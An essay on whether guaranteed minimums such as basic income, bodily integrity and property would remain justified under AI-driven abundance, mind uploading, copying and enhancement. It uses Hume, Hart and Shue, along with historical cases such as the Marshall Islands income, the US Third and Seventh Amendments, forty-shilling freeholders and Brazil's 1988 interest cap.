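# Whether rights and welfare floors fixed today would survive abundance, mind uploading, copying and radical enhancement

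## What a floor is and which conditions might change beneath it

A floor, in law and politics, is a minimum guaranteed to everyone it covers. A minimum income is a floor of goods, and the rule that a surgeon needs a patient's consent before operating is a floor of protection. Some people want to agree on a short list of floors before the transition, the period when artificial intelligence comes to outperform humans at nearly all work and transforms the economy and technology. The usual candidates are an income, control over one's own body, property and privacy. The drafters would be writing under present conditions, and it is not obvious that their guarantees would still work under very different ones.

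The simplest case is a law that pays every person a fixed income, regardless of earnings or wealth. The Marshall Islands has had something close to this, a universal basic income for its citizens, since November 2025. Each citizen, including children, receives about US$200 a quarter, so a family of five gets $1,000 (Evans, *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*, 2026). The money came at first from a fixed allotment of $6.6 million a quarter. Between the first and second payments, the number of people on the register rose from 33,119 to 40,610, so each payment dropped to about $160 (Johnson, *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym on March 27*, 2026). A World Bank grant then brought the payments back up. *Beyond Cash*, by Nematova and Ryu, reports 40,714 recipients for August 2026. The number had little room to grow further, because the country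 has only about 43,000 citizens.

If people could be copied like software, one citizen could make 40,000 copies in an afternoon and nearly double the number of claimants (the people whom the floor covers and who can therefore demand what it guarantees), without anyone amending or breaking the law. If the fund were fixed, everyone's payment would fall by about half; if the payment were fixed, the quarterly bill would rise from about $8 million to about $16 million. Nothing would stop the next citizen from doing the same. The administrators could refuse to pay the copies, but then they would have to explain why a copy is not a person. They now decide who counts by checking travel records, and they drop most citizens who have been abroad for more than 90 days, but those records would not help them decide whether a copy counts.

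A substantive provision fixes an outcome, while a procedural provision fixes how people decide outcomes. A 20-mile-an-hour limit outside a school is substantive; the rule that the council must hold a public hearing before changing the limit is procedural. Entrenching a provision means making it harder to change than ordinary law, or even impossible to change. A tennis club has entrenched its ownership of its courts if it sets its subscription by simple majority but requires three quarters of the members to approve selling the courts.

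Floors are substantive provisions, and their supporters often want them entrenched because a guarantee that the next majority can repeal offers little protection. But entrenchment can also keep a flawed floor in place long after everyone has noticed the flaw, and AI may make such floors even harder to change. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest "very tentatively" that engineers could build AI systems to enforce constitutions and treaties permanently, with exact copies of the enforcing minds to keep their commitment from drifting. Their examples of what such a system might protect include both minority rights and tyrannical rule.

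### Five conditions that might change

Abundance, a state in which most goods that people now lack are nearly free, changes prices and wages. Prices fall, so a fixed sum buys more. The effect on wages is less obvious. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In this economy, wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. An employer will not pay a translator, for example, more than the price of the computing that would produce the same translation.

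In a simplified version of the model, output is proportional to C + hL, where C is the stock of computing power, L is the number of workers, and h is the computing needed to do one worker's job. Workers as a group receive the fraction hL / (C + hL) of income, which goes to zero as C grows without limit. The individual wage depends on h and does not go to zero, so people could still earn something even if labour's share were near zero. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's view that much of today's work "may never be automated", because the computing has more important uses.

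Economists disagree about how wages would change on the way to abundance. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that a competitive economy with constant returns to scale has a wage-maximising labour share, which depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. When the labour share is above that level, further automation raises wages even as it reduces labour's share of output. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above it, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These results are weaker evidence about an economy in which machines could do all the work, because they concern economies in which machines did only some of it.

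Some things stay scarce even in a very rich economy. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful scenarios, notes that positional goods stay zero-sum under abundance. The value of a positional good, such as the best view in town, depends on having more or better than others, so growth cannot supply it to everyone.

Uploading takes away the body. An upload is a person whose mind runs on a computer as an emulation of a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by running the same internal causal process at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation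 would find the memory or report that it was missing.

An uploaded person would consist of stored data and a machine to run it, and somebody else might own the machine. The original body might not survive uploading. To map a brain's wiring today, researchers preserve it chemically after death and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside whether the person would survive. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can amount to survival, much as waking from a coma does.

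Copying changes the number of claimants, and it does not require uploading, because an AI system that was a person from the start could also be copied. On income, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas biological humans would need such rules only in the very long run.

Speed alone could make a fixed floor inadequate, even for a mind that is never copied. On Bostrom and Shulman's account, subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. An income of $800 a year would give it 80 cents for each year it experiences. A law that lets the police hold a suspect for a day without charge would let them hold this mind for what feels like nearly three years.

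Speed also matters to slower people. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical rate but on digital timescales, anyone with an ordinary human lifespan would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. At a thousand times the pace, an upheaval that happens once a century would happen about every five weeks. A property right that has lasted two hundred years has not had to survive upheavals that frequent.

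Radical enhancement means changes that take a person's abilities or lifespan far outside the present human range. It removes the rough equality among the people a floor covers, which many familiar liberties depend on. Free speech for everyone is tolerable partly because no speaker is a thousand times more persuasive than the audience. Bostrom and Shulman argue that freedom of speech, thought and reproduction would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. Their reasoning depends on what the speaker can do, so it should also hold for an enhanced human with the same powers.

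All five conditions are conjectural in the strong forms given here, some more than others. Current estimates put human uploading a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method yet records the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons and single spikes. The largest brain map to date, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, is of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons compared with a human's 86 billion. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that full emulations of a fly or zebrafish brain could come in three to eight years and that a human one was "likely a few decades away".

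Copying is conjectural for a different reason. Anyone can copy software now, but nobody knows whether any software is or will become a person. Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is "not obvious" whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. Speed is conjectural for the same reason, and also requires fast enough hardware. Abundance requires AI that can do nearly all work, and radical enhancement requires medicine or engineering that nobody has yet.

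These conditions need not arrive together. Goods could become nearly free decades before anyone uploads a human brain, and copyable AI persons could appear in an economy that still has a housing shortage. The combination matters because one change can undo another's effect on the same floor. For example, abundance makes a generous income cheap to guarantee, but unlimited copying makes it expensive again by adding recipients.

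### The twelve principles

Asking whether a floor would last requires its wording. The "Principles for Human Dignity in the Age of AI" is a convenient text, made up of twelve short guarantees that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt published with a commentary in *Human Dignity* (2025). They began at a May 2025 workshop on positive futures with AI, where David Dalrymple proposed that protecting a simple set of rights could be desirable. A session there developed the ideas, and Cotton-Barratt later had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write much of the text. He left it alone for several months, decided it was not ready to release as a manifesto, and published it in December as if reviewing somebody else's document.

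The principles fall into three groups. "Integrity of Person" covers body, mind, true belief, mental privacy and property. "Wellbeing" covers material security, health, education and community. "Autonomy & Agency" covers the traditional civil liberties, choices that have real consequences, and the freedom of persons and communities to adopt or refuse technology.

Five of the twelve bear most directly on the changed conditions, and their wording matters:

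- **Body.** Every person has fundamental rights over their own body, and nobody may alter it or intervene in it without free and informed consent, where it is reasonable to seek consent.
- **Mind.** Nobody may alter or manipulate a person's thoughts, memories or mental processes without consent.
- **Privacy.** Thoughts and inner experiences stay private unless the person shares them. Surveillance of mental states, and detailed inference about them by any technology, require informed consent.
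- **Property.** People keep whatever they own that serves as "an extension of self", whether it is a physical object, a digital asset or something they have created. Taking or destroying these things requires consent and a fair exchange.
- **Material security.** Every person has a right to an environment that will keep them safe. In a world of great abundance this extends to resources sufficient for flourishing as well as survival.

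The drafters plainly had some of the changed conditions in mind. The clause on material security guarantees more as abundance grows, and the last of the twelve principles lets people go as far as "embracing radical enhancement". The text doesn't mention copies or fast minds. It also includes no right to have children, a gap Cotton-Barratt himself points out. The preamble limits the principles to humans but leaves open whether an upload is human.

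The text is provisional. Cotton-Barratt calls the principles on material security and health "aspirational, at least for now", and hopes for more deliberation before any open letter, let alone a law. He argues for starting early because he expects people who trust the minimum to find it easier to cooperate during the transition. The text is still interesting for this problem because it is short, its authors wrote it for the transition, and most of it fixes outcomes.

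### Wrong, outdated or unenforced

People may object to a floor because it was wrong from the start, because it is poorly delivered, or because it has become outdated. Only the third objection bears on whether today's floors would survive. The Marshall Islands income has already drawn the first two. Kitlang Kabua, a senator, told Evans that payments should go only to those most in need, and on conditions such as keeping their children in school. If Kabua is right, the floor was wrong when the government adopted it and would still be wrong even if nothing changed afterwards. Nematova and Ryu worry that access to banks is uneven across the islands, so some recipients may find it hard to use a payment that the records show as delivered. In that case the guarantee itself may be sound, and the remedy is better banking and better connections. The copying case is an example of the third objection.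 The floor was reasonable when adopted and the state pays what it promised, but the guarantee fails because the facts have changed.

Cotton-Barratt's commentary shows how easily the complaints get mixed together. He asks whether the principle on bodily integrity implies a right to abortion or forbids it, and whether the one on property would stop a government from taxing a trillionaire. Both questions are about defects in the current draft that exist even without mind uploading. His doubt that autocratic countries would sign up to the traditional liberties is about adoption and enforcement. One remark does concern changing facts: the abortion question might become less thorny if embryos could develop outside a person, which is an example of how new conditions can fix a problem with a floor as well as create one.

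A rough test of whether a guarantee has gone out of date is to hold its wording and the effort at enforcement fixed, change only the facts, and see whether it stops working as it used to. The test is harder to apply when the wording was always ambiguous. "Every person" in the Marshall Islands law, for example, does not specify whether copies count. Once copies exist, it makes more sense to call such a law out of date than defective from the start, because the gap did no harm while there were no copies, and a drafter who had closed it in 2025 would have been answering a question that no claimant could yet raise.

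## Why a right can lose its point when the facts of life change

The test assumes that changed facts can undo a guarantee by themselves, even if nobody amends it and everybody goes on enforcing it. Philosophers were defending that assumption long before anyone thought about uploads. Applied to floors, the argument runs as follows:

1. A floor earns its justification by protecting an interest against a danger, given certain facts about people and the world.
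2. The transition would change those facts.
3. Once the facts behind a rule are gone, the rule is pointless or harmful.
4. So some present floors will lose their justification.

Each guarantee has to be considered separately. Anyone who claims that one will lapse must identify the fact that supports it and show that the transition would remove that fact. A cure for ageing, for example, would change human life enormously without weakening the case against torture.

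### Hume's extremes and Hart's land crabs

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that justice has its sole origin in usefulness to the public. He imagined worlds in which justice would be useless and asked whether people there would still practise it. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, he thought, nobody would have invented property, because anyone who lost a thing could pick up another just as good. He pointed out that people already leave air and water in common, and that a country with plenty of land and very little water might have property in water but not in land.

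Extreme want has a similar effect. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will keep them alive, whoever owns it. Hume noted that even in milder shortages, the authorities open private granaries without asking the owners. Property rules are meant to make people happy and secure, which they can't do for people who would starve by obeying them.

These two cases cover both halves of the third premise. Amid plenty a property rule serves no purpose, and in a famine enforcing it kills people. Hume wrote that such changes "suspend" the obligation. The word fits the famine case because the granary owners get their rights back when the harvest comes in. A welfare floor that had lost its point might regain it too, which is a reason to hesitate before repealing it.

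Hume also imagined people who cared about their neighbours' interests as much as their own. They would need no promises or boundary markers, and he thought families already come some way towards this. In *Justice and Property*, an extract from his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that abundance and generosity would destroy the idea of justice only by making it useless. Real life lies between the extremes, with goods fairly scarce and people fairly selfish. Later philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

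The abundance case is limited, because the "justice" that abundance makes useless is mostly respect for property. People in a land of plenty would have no reason to steal, but they could still hit each other, so they would still need rules against violence.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart extended the argument to violence in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He asked readers to suppose that people became invulnerable to one another, "clad perhaps like giant land crabs", and could extract their food from the air. Rules against violence, and the minimal property rules that let people grow and keep food, would then no longer be necessary. Hart thought that, as things are, there would be no point in having other laws without these rules.

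*Laws and Morals*, a chapter of Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), develops this into five "truisms" about people and their surroundings. Given that people want to survive, each truism is a reason for having certain rules:

- Human vulnerability: people sometimes attack each other, and attacks usually hurt, so they need rules against violence.
- Approximate equality: nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, so everyone has something to gain from mutual restraint.
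- Limited altruism: angels would not need rules against harming others, and devils would break them at any cost to themselves. People are somewhere in between, so the rules are both necessary and possible.
- Limited resources: food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work, so people need some form of property, though not necessarily individual property.
- Limited understanding and strength of will: most people can see the benefit of the rules, but some would cheat, so those who comply need the protection of sanctions.

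Hart called the resulting rules about persons, property and promises the minimum content of natural law. He thought the rules were necessary only while people and the world keep these features.

His claim is weaker than the third premise. If people became invulnerable, he wrote, "there would vanish one obvious reason" for the rule against killing. Other reasons could remain, and a rule can stop being necessary without becoming pointless. If nobody could be allergic to anything, shops would not need to list allergens for safety, but a vegetarian might still want to know whether the soup contained fish.

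### Protection against standard threats

Hume and Hart wrote about justice and law in general, and Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) applies a similar idea to individual rights. For Shue, someone with a right can justifiably demand that society guarantee their enjoyment of something against standard threats, roughly the common dangers that society can do something about. Shue derived this structure from rights to security, subsistence and liberty, and cautioned that some moral rights may lack parts of it.

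*Standard Threats* (Reeves, 2015) uses an example to show why the word "standard" matters. In one country, the police protect everyone adequately, but a private citizen still kidnaps and tortures a neighbour. In another, the police rarely investigate crimes in a certain region, and after a series of similar attacks there, the same thing happens. The victims suffer equally, but only the second country seems to have violated its victim's human rights, because it failed to guard against a foreseeable danger.

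Shue never fully explained what makes a threat a "standard" one. Reeves answers that institutions violate human rights mostly by raising the risk to important interests above an acceptable background level. That level can't be zero, because almost everything people do carries some risk to others. An institution can violate rights without injuring anyone, just as a gunman who fires into a crowd and misses has still wronged the people in it.

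On this account, new facts can change what a right requires while the interest it protects stays the same. The right to a fair trial protects people from wrongful imprisonment, and Reeves argues that what it requires depends largely on what reduces the risk of a mistaken conviction in the circumstances. If a future method of establishing guilt made far fewer mistakes than juries, the case for juries would weaken, but people would have as strong an interest as ever in avoiding wrongful imprisonment.

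Changed facts can also make a right more demanding. Suppose a country accepts a one in 10,000 chance per year that some industrial hazard will kill a given resident. The resident's total risk is about 0.8% over 80 years, but about 63% over a lifespan of 10,000 years. Under a safety standard that was reasonable for ordinary people, the hazard would probably kill most people with lifespans that long.

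In *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), Charles Beitz sets three conditions for a human right, according to Ling's *Book Review*. The right must protect an important interest, the threat to that interest must be predictable and one a state can redress by law or policy, and foreign states must have the means and some reason to act if the person's own state fails. If Ling's summary is right, a right could lapse either because the threat had disappeared or because no law or policy could redress it any longer. For example, if someone in the future could read anyone's mind and no state could prevent it, mental privacy might fail the second condition when people most wanted it protected.

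### Rights that do not depend on danger

Other philosophers reject the first premise, at least for some rights. In *Personal Rights and Public Space*, Nagel (1995) treats rights as a status of inviolability that every member of the moral community has. This status does not depend on costs and benefits, so nobody may sacrifice a person for the collective good, or even to prevent greater harm to others.

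Kamm (1992), in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status*, connects such restrictions with the idea of the person as an end. Suppose morality allowed someone to kill one innocent person to prevent two other murders. Everyone, including the two people saved, would then be the kind of being that others may kill for such a purpose. In Kamm's view, the permission itself would make them all less inviolable, whether or not anyone ever acted on it.

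If permitting a right to be violated lowers people's standing even when they are in no danger, then safety cannot make that right redundant. Suppose a country legalised slavery after two centuries without it, certain that nobody would ever buy a slave. The law would not threaten anyone's safety or freedom, but citizens would have good reason to object to what it implied about them.

The status view also applies to speech. Nagel argues that the state must protect even bigoted and offensive expression, because it has no legitimate authority to rule on the content. Bostrom and Shulman expect that free speech will need adapting once some speakers are superhumanly persuasive. But on Nagel's reasoning, it is not obvious why more persuasive speakers would give the state that authority.

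Kamm's argument has two weak points. A person's status may depend on several things, so a morality that permitted killing one person to save two might make up for the lost status elsewhere, for example by giving everyone a stronger claim to rescue. And if inviolability is worth having, it is unclear why it should not be weighed against the extra lives like any other good. These objections weaken the strict ban on killing one to save two more than they weaken the modest claim that people have a standing that others should respect even when nothing threatens them. Shue's account is compatible with that modest claim too. A note in *Basic Rights* says that moral claim-rights, which place other people under a duty, contribute to self-respect.

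The status view supports some floors much better than others. Nagel (2008), in *The Value of Inviolability*, thinks there is probably no harm in calling guaranteed minimums "rights", as long as nobody confuses them with negative rights, which forbid others to do certain things to a person. Inviolability concerns negative rights, so it directly supports the principle that nobody may alter a person's body without consent, but gives little support to an income floor of $200 a quarter.

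### Touching someone who cannot be hurt

The two views differ when a stranger runs a hand over the shell of one of Hart's armoured people without asking. The touch doesn't injure her, and there was never any risk that it would.

On the status view, the stranger has wronged her, because it was up to her who touched her. On the simplest protective view, he has not wronged her, because the rule against touching people was there to protect them from injury, and injury is now impossible. Likewise, a gunman who fired into a crowd of armoured people would impose no risk of injury on them. Reeves leaves room for a separate ban on intentional harm, but it isn't clear that a harmless touch would fall under it.

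The simple protective answer looks wrong even for ordinary bodies. If a surgeon removes a harmless mole from a sedated patient without asking, the patient has grounds for complaint, even if the operation goes perfectly and improves the patient's appearance.

A defender of the protective view can repair it by counting interests other than physical safety. The armoured woman may care about controlling who touches her, or about not being humiliated, and strangers can still threaten those interests however thick her shell is. This saves the first premise but makes the argument from changed facts harder to use. If the rule against touching protects control as well as safety, showing that safety no longer requires the rule removes only one of the reasons for it.

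The status view is harder to defend if we extend the case. Suppose she cannot feel the touch, would not mind it, and lives among people who greet strangers by stroking their shells. It is then hard to see what would be wrong with touching her. A defender could reply that the custom amounts to consent, or that a touch with no meaning does not intrude on anyone. But either reply makes the content of the right depend on feelings and customs, which can change. So even if the status is permanent, what it forbids can change.

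The third premise therefore needs rewording. A rule becomes pointless only when all the reasons for it have gone, including reasons its drafters never wrote down. But it can do more harm than good before then, while some of those reasons still hold.

### Which of Hart's truisms would survive

Of Hart's five truisms, approximate equality is the most vulnerable to these changes. Hart thought nobody could dominate others for long because even the strongest must sleep, but he acknowledged that this would change if some people were immensely stronger and needed less rest. Radical enhancement could make some people that strong. Differences in speed would make the need for rest unequal, since a person's eight hours of sleep would last about eleven months for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one. Copying also weakens the truism. Hart claimed that no individual could dominate the rest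 without co-operation, but an individual with 40,000 copies might get all the co-operation it needed from them.

Vulnerability would mostly change form rather than disappear. An upload has no body to injure, but whoever owns the machine it runs on might be able to pause, edit or delete it. Backups would protect it against accidents, but not against someone who also controlled the backups. Enhancement might toughen biological bodies, but that would offer little extra protection if it strengthened attackers equally. None of the five conditions guarantees anyone immunity from attack.

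Abundance would come close to Hart's imagined case of people who can take food from the air, at least for ordinary goods, though positional goods would stay scarce. Instead of food, uploads would need electricity and computing, and unlimited copying could make both scarce again.

None of the five conditions removes limited altruism, although abundance might leave people with less to fight over. Copies are a special case. Hume described perfect benevolence as a state in which each person is "a second self" to every other, and a person's copies might feel that way about each other, at least at first. They could then share everything and need no property among themselves. They would still need rules for dealing with everyone else, and outsiders would have more to fear from such a loyal group than from an ordinary one.

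Enhancement could improve people's understanding and perhaps their willpower. That would reduce rule-breaking by people who are short-sighted, but not by people who can see that they would get away with it. Sanctions against the second group also depend on approximate equality. In Hart's account, enforcement works because the people who accept the rules are together stronger than those who break them.

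Copying would also disturb a fact outside the five. In his 1958 article, Hart observed that social, moral and legal life depends on bodies changing slowly enough for people to recognise each other as the same individuals. If a tenant became two identical tenants overnight, the landlord would not know which of them had signed the lease.

Limited resources and approximate equality are the two truisms most likely to stop being true, and losing them would affect floors differently. If resources were no longer scarce, some property rules would guard against a danger that no longer existed. The loss of approximate equality would increase the danger to weaker people, and stronger people would lose one of their main reasons for restraint.

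### When humans are the weaker party

Hume also considered the loss of equality. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could have no rights or property against us, and would keep their possessions only by our permission.

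Hume argued that a species too weak to resist a stronger one has no rights against it, and he wrote that animals are plainly in this position with respect to humans. In a world of superhuman AI systems or radically enhanced people, unenhanced humans might be the weak species. If Hume was right, they would have no rights against the stronger parties, even if earlier generations had written such rights into a constitution.

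In *Laws and Morals*, Hart makes a similar prediction about power but doesn't draw Hume's conclusion about what the strong owe. He wrote that if some people were vastly more powerful than others, the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get. He compared this with relations between unequal states, where law has covered only matters that no powerful state regards as vital. He also stressed that a workable society must protect some of its members but need not protect them all, as slave societies had shown. The minimum content of natural law was therefore never enough to justify a floor for everyone.

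Hume says that our humanity still requires us to treat the weak kindly. That is worth something, but the weak cannot demand kindness, just as a well-treated dog cannot demand that its owner keep treating it well. A welfare floor gives people more because they can demand what it guarantees.

Hume's examples are more hopeful for the weak than his principle is. He took the superiority of Europeans over American Indians for granted, but he wrote that it "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" as humans are with animals, and to throw off justice and even humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans were wrong about their position, a mistake that will always be convenient for the stronger party. Hume also observed that men, when united, are strong enough to keep women in slavery, yet women are commonly able to break up the alliance and share in men's rights. So on his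 account, the weak fall outside justice only if they are completely helpless and the strong stay united. Humans might avoid that position for some time if the stronger parties had competing interests and some of them found humans useful or likeable.

Jeremy Bentham's view of slavery suggests a more direct reply. Hart reports that Bentham thought the question was whether slaves suffer, not whether they can reason. Their ability to retaliate seems just as irrelevant. But this reply supports concern for the weak more easily than it supports rights, because a utilitarian who counts human suffering must also count everyone else's interests. If humans shared the world with trillions of contented copies, the copies' interests might outweigh human interests.

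The standard-threat account reverses Hume's conclusion. If a right is a justified demand for protection, people who cannot resist need it more, and a note in *Basic Rights* describes the politically powerful as people "against whom people need protection". Hume and Shue both make rights depend on facts about the world, but they differ over whose position matters. Hume held that dealings with creatures too weak to resist "could not be called society", because society supposes some degree of equality, so rules that would benefit only the weak do not count as useful to society. Shue starts from what a threatened person can reasonably demand. Kamm and Nagel reach the same result as Shue for a different reason, which is that inviolability does not depend on being able to fight back.

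Shue's starting point is better for judging floors, because a floor is meant to protect people who could not secure its benefits by force. On his account, a floor that stronger parties ignored would still apply but go unenforced. That would not stop anyone from deleting an upload or seizing a house, but the victims would have a valid complaint, which could matter a great deal if the stronger parties disagreed about how to treat them.

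## How entrenched provisions have gone out of date

Nobody has yet had to apply a constitution to an upload, but courts and legislatures have often had to apply old guarantees to facts that the drafters did not expect. A guarantee can stop working in several ways while its wording stays the same. Six of these failure modes matter for floors:

- Idle: the danger that the drafters had in mind has gone. A village ban on galloping down the high street is idle once nobody rides.
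- Eroded: the danger remains, but the measure in the wording has shrunk. A £5 fine that hurt in 1960 may now cost less than a day's parking.
- Obstructive: the floor blocks something that would serve people better. A rule that hospitals must keep records on paper, meant to protect patients, may stop a doctor in another town from seeing them in an emergency.
- Indeterminate: a key term no longer picks out one thing. "Death" became such a term once ventilators could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had stopped working.
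- Jointly unsatisfiable: nobody can meet this floor and another one together, though either would be possible alone. A school that promises a place to every local child, and no class above 20, will break one promise or the other if enough families move in.
- Exploitable: people manufacture claims under the floor by arranging to meet its conditions. A city that pays for every rat's tail may find that people have started breeding rats.

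Idle and eroded floors can look alike because neither seems to have much effect. Raising the amount would repair an eroded floor like the £5 fine, but no similar change would revive an idle one like the ban on galloping. Keeping an idle floor does almost no harm, whereas an obstructive one does some harm every year. People disagree about whether the words of an indeterminate floor cover a claim, but they may all agree that the words of an exploitable one do. Joint unsatisfiability is a property of a set of floors, so reading them one at a time won't reveal it.

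One change can cause several failures. If Marshall Islanders could copy themselves, "every person" in their income law would be indeterminate until someone ruled on whether copies count. If the ruling included copies, the law would then be exploitable, because people could copy themselves to collect more payments.

### Soldiers in the house

The Third Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids the government to quarter soldiers in peacetime "in any house, without the consent of the Owner". In wartime, the government may do so only as the law prescribes. The amendment arose from American resentment of British laws on housing troops. Modern armies live in barracks, and the amendment has become the standard example of a right with little use today.

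In April 1979, prison officers across New York went on strike, and the governor called out the National Guard. About 260 guardsmen came to Mid-Orange, a prison where some staff rented rooms on the grounds for $36 a month. The prison made the strikers clear their rooms and housed guardsmen there until the strike ended in May. Two officers, Marianne Engblom and Charles Palmer, sued.

In *Engblom v. Carey* (1982), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to interpret the Third Amendment with no earlier case to follow. The judges agreed that National Guardsmen were soldiers and that the amendment bound the states. The word "Owner" was harder to apply, because the correction officers were at most tenants. The court extended it to people in lawful possession who have a right to exclude others. It reasoned that the amendment protects privacy in the home, and that it would be odd to deny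 tenants this protection when even hotel guests are protected against unreasonable searches.

The officers still lost. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found the officials immune because the right had not been clearly established by 1979, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision in 1983. The right had gone 188 years without litigation, which left the officials with no precedent to follow. So a right that has long gone unused may not fully protect people when the danger it guards against returns.

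The amendment gained a second use in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), when the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives and cited the amendment as one source of a general right to privacy. Repealing it as obsolete in 1950 would have removed a small part of that argument.

### Twenty dollars and forty shillings

The Seventh Amendment, also from 1791, preserves the right to a jury in federal civil cases when the amount in dispute "shall exceed twenty dollars". Because inflation has reduced the real value of twenty dollars, the right now formally covers much smaller disputes than it did originally. Inflation has the opposite effect on a guaranteed payment fixed in dollars, which protects people less as money loses value.

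Restoring the original value of the Seventh Amendment's $20 threshold for jury trials would mean choosing a conversion method, and the candidates give $20, a little under $400, or about $7,000. Nobody has much reason to choose, because most tiny claims never reach a court that the amendment governs. Congress lets federal courts hear ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake.

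Erosion had larger effects on English elections. In the early fifteenth century, Parliament complained that people of "low estate" were crowding county elections, and limited the vote to freeholders (people who owned their land rather than leasing it) whose land was worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year. UK Parliament's *Knights of the shire* dates the statute to 1429, but other sources give 1430 because that Parliament sat through the winter.

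Parliament never adjusted the sum for inflation, and over 400 years even half a percent a year multiplies prices by about seven. So more and more of the people the statute was meant to exclude qualified to vote. Most people today would call that an improvement, which suggests that erosion is a loss only if the original measure deserved to last.

The rule also remained complicated. Surrey History Centre's *The parliamentary franchise before 1918* notes that there were many lawsuits over who counted as a forty-shilling freeholder. UK Parliament gives 1832 as the year the qualification was abolished, but the Reform Act of that year kept it for many freeholders and added other qualifications. The sum was not entrenched, since any Parliament could have changed it by an ordinary vote, but a provision can stay out of date for centuries simply because the people able to change it see no reason to.

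### Making voters out of land

Landowners could also exploit the forty-shilling rule. A man with land worth £20 a year had one vote, but if he split the land into ten freeholds worth forty shillings each and conveyed them to ten dependants, he could expect to control ten votes. As rents rose, each vote required less land, so he could divide the same estate into more freeholds.

The *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695* voided any conveyance made "in order to multiply Voices", and allowed only one vote for each house. The ban evidently did not end the practice, because in 1711 Parliament passed another act "for the more effectual preventing" of such conveyances in county elections, and in 1713 a third to explain how the second valued freeholds.

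Landowners in colonial Virginia did much the same. Encyclopedia Virginia's *An Act to declare who shall have a right to vote* reproduces a 1736 law passed in response to sham leases of "small and inconsiderable parcels of land" and subdivided town lots. It required county voters to hold 100 acres, or 25 with a house and plantation. They also had to have possessed the land for a year before the election was called, unless they got it by inheritance or marriage. Anyone who made a fraudulent conveyance owed £40 to whoever sued for it.

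It is hard to prove why somebody gave away a field, and both legislatures backed up their bans on bad motives with tests that were easier to apply. The year's wait made it hard to create voters at short notice. Inflation also could not erode the acreage test, an advantage the Virginians may not have intended.

These remedies worked on property, which a court can treat as if it had never changed hands. If a court disallowed the claims of 40,000 copied Marshall Islanders, those people would still exist.

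### Brazil's cap on interest

Brazil's 1988 constitution capped real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, at 12% a year and made charging more a crime of usury. The cap began as an attempt to fix an older one, a 1933 decree that had in effect limited interest to 12% without adjusting for inflation. De Faro (1994), in *The Constitution, interest and the economy*, blames very high inflation for making the 1933 limit ineffective. If prices rise sevenfold in a year, someone who lends 100 and gets back 112 has lost 84% of the money's value.

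The National Monetary Council, a regulator created after the 1964 coup, had also exempted banks from it by resolution, and the Supreme Court accepted the exemption (Berni and da Rosa, 2022, *O papel das instituições e da doutrina jurídica na resistência à Constituição*). Putting a real rate into the constitution was meant to deal with both inflation and exemptions by regulators.

The assembly approved the cap by 314 votes to 112. Afonso describes the vote in *Memória da Assembleia Constituinte de 1987/1988* as a conflict between debtors, mostly in farming, and the banks. The banks and the government lobbied hard before the second round, but a motion to remove the figure won only 241 of the 280 votes it needed.

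The constitution took effect on October 5, 1988. The next day, the government's chief legal adviser issued an opinion that the cap could not apply until Congress had passed a general law on the financial system, and the central bank told lenders to carry on as before. The Supreme Court agreed in 1991, by six votes to four. Congress never passed the law, and a constitutional amendment deleted the cap on May 29, 2003.

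Köhler, an economist on the Senate's staff, thinks in *O limite constitucional dos juros* that nobody could have enforced Brazil's constitutional limit on interest rates. Köhler calculates that inflation averaged 17.7% a month in 1987 and 1988, and it was erratic. Indexed contracts used the previous month's figure, which could be far from the current rate. In one of Köhler's examples, a lender charging 1,000% a year expects a real return of 11.7% if inflation is 21% a month. If inflation turns out to be 22.5%, the real return is minus 3.7%. Brazil also had several respectable price indices, and each side to a contract could pick the one that suited it.

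Replacing a nominal cap with a real one therefore stopped the erosion but made the cap somewhat indeterminate, though how much is disputed. Fernando Gasparian, who proposed the cap, told the assembly that any court could work out a real rate, since banks did so every month for savings accounts. One of the four dissenting judges called the concept clear and simple.

Wald (2004), in *A Emenda Constitucional nº 40 e a autonomia do Banco Central*, says the banks would have had to close if the cap had applied immediately. Wald was not neutral, because he had written one of the legal opinions that, by Berni and da Rosa's count, filled 75 of the 81 pages of the lead judge's reasoning on the merits. Nobody enforced the cap, so his prediction can't be checked.

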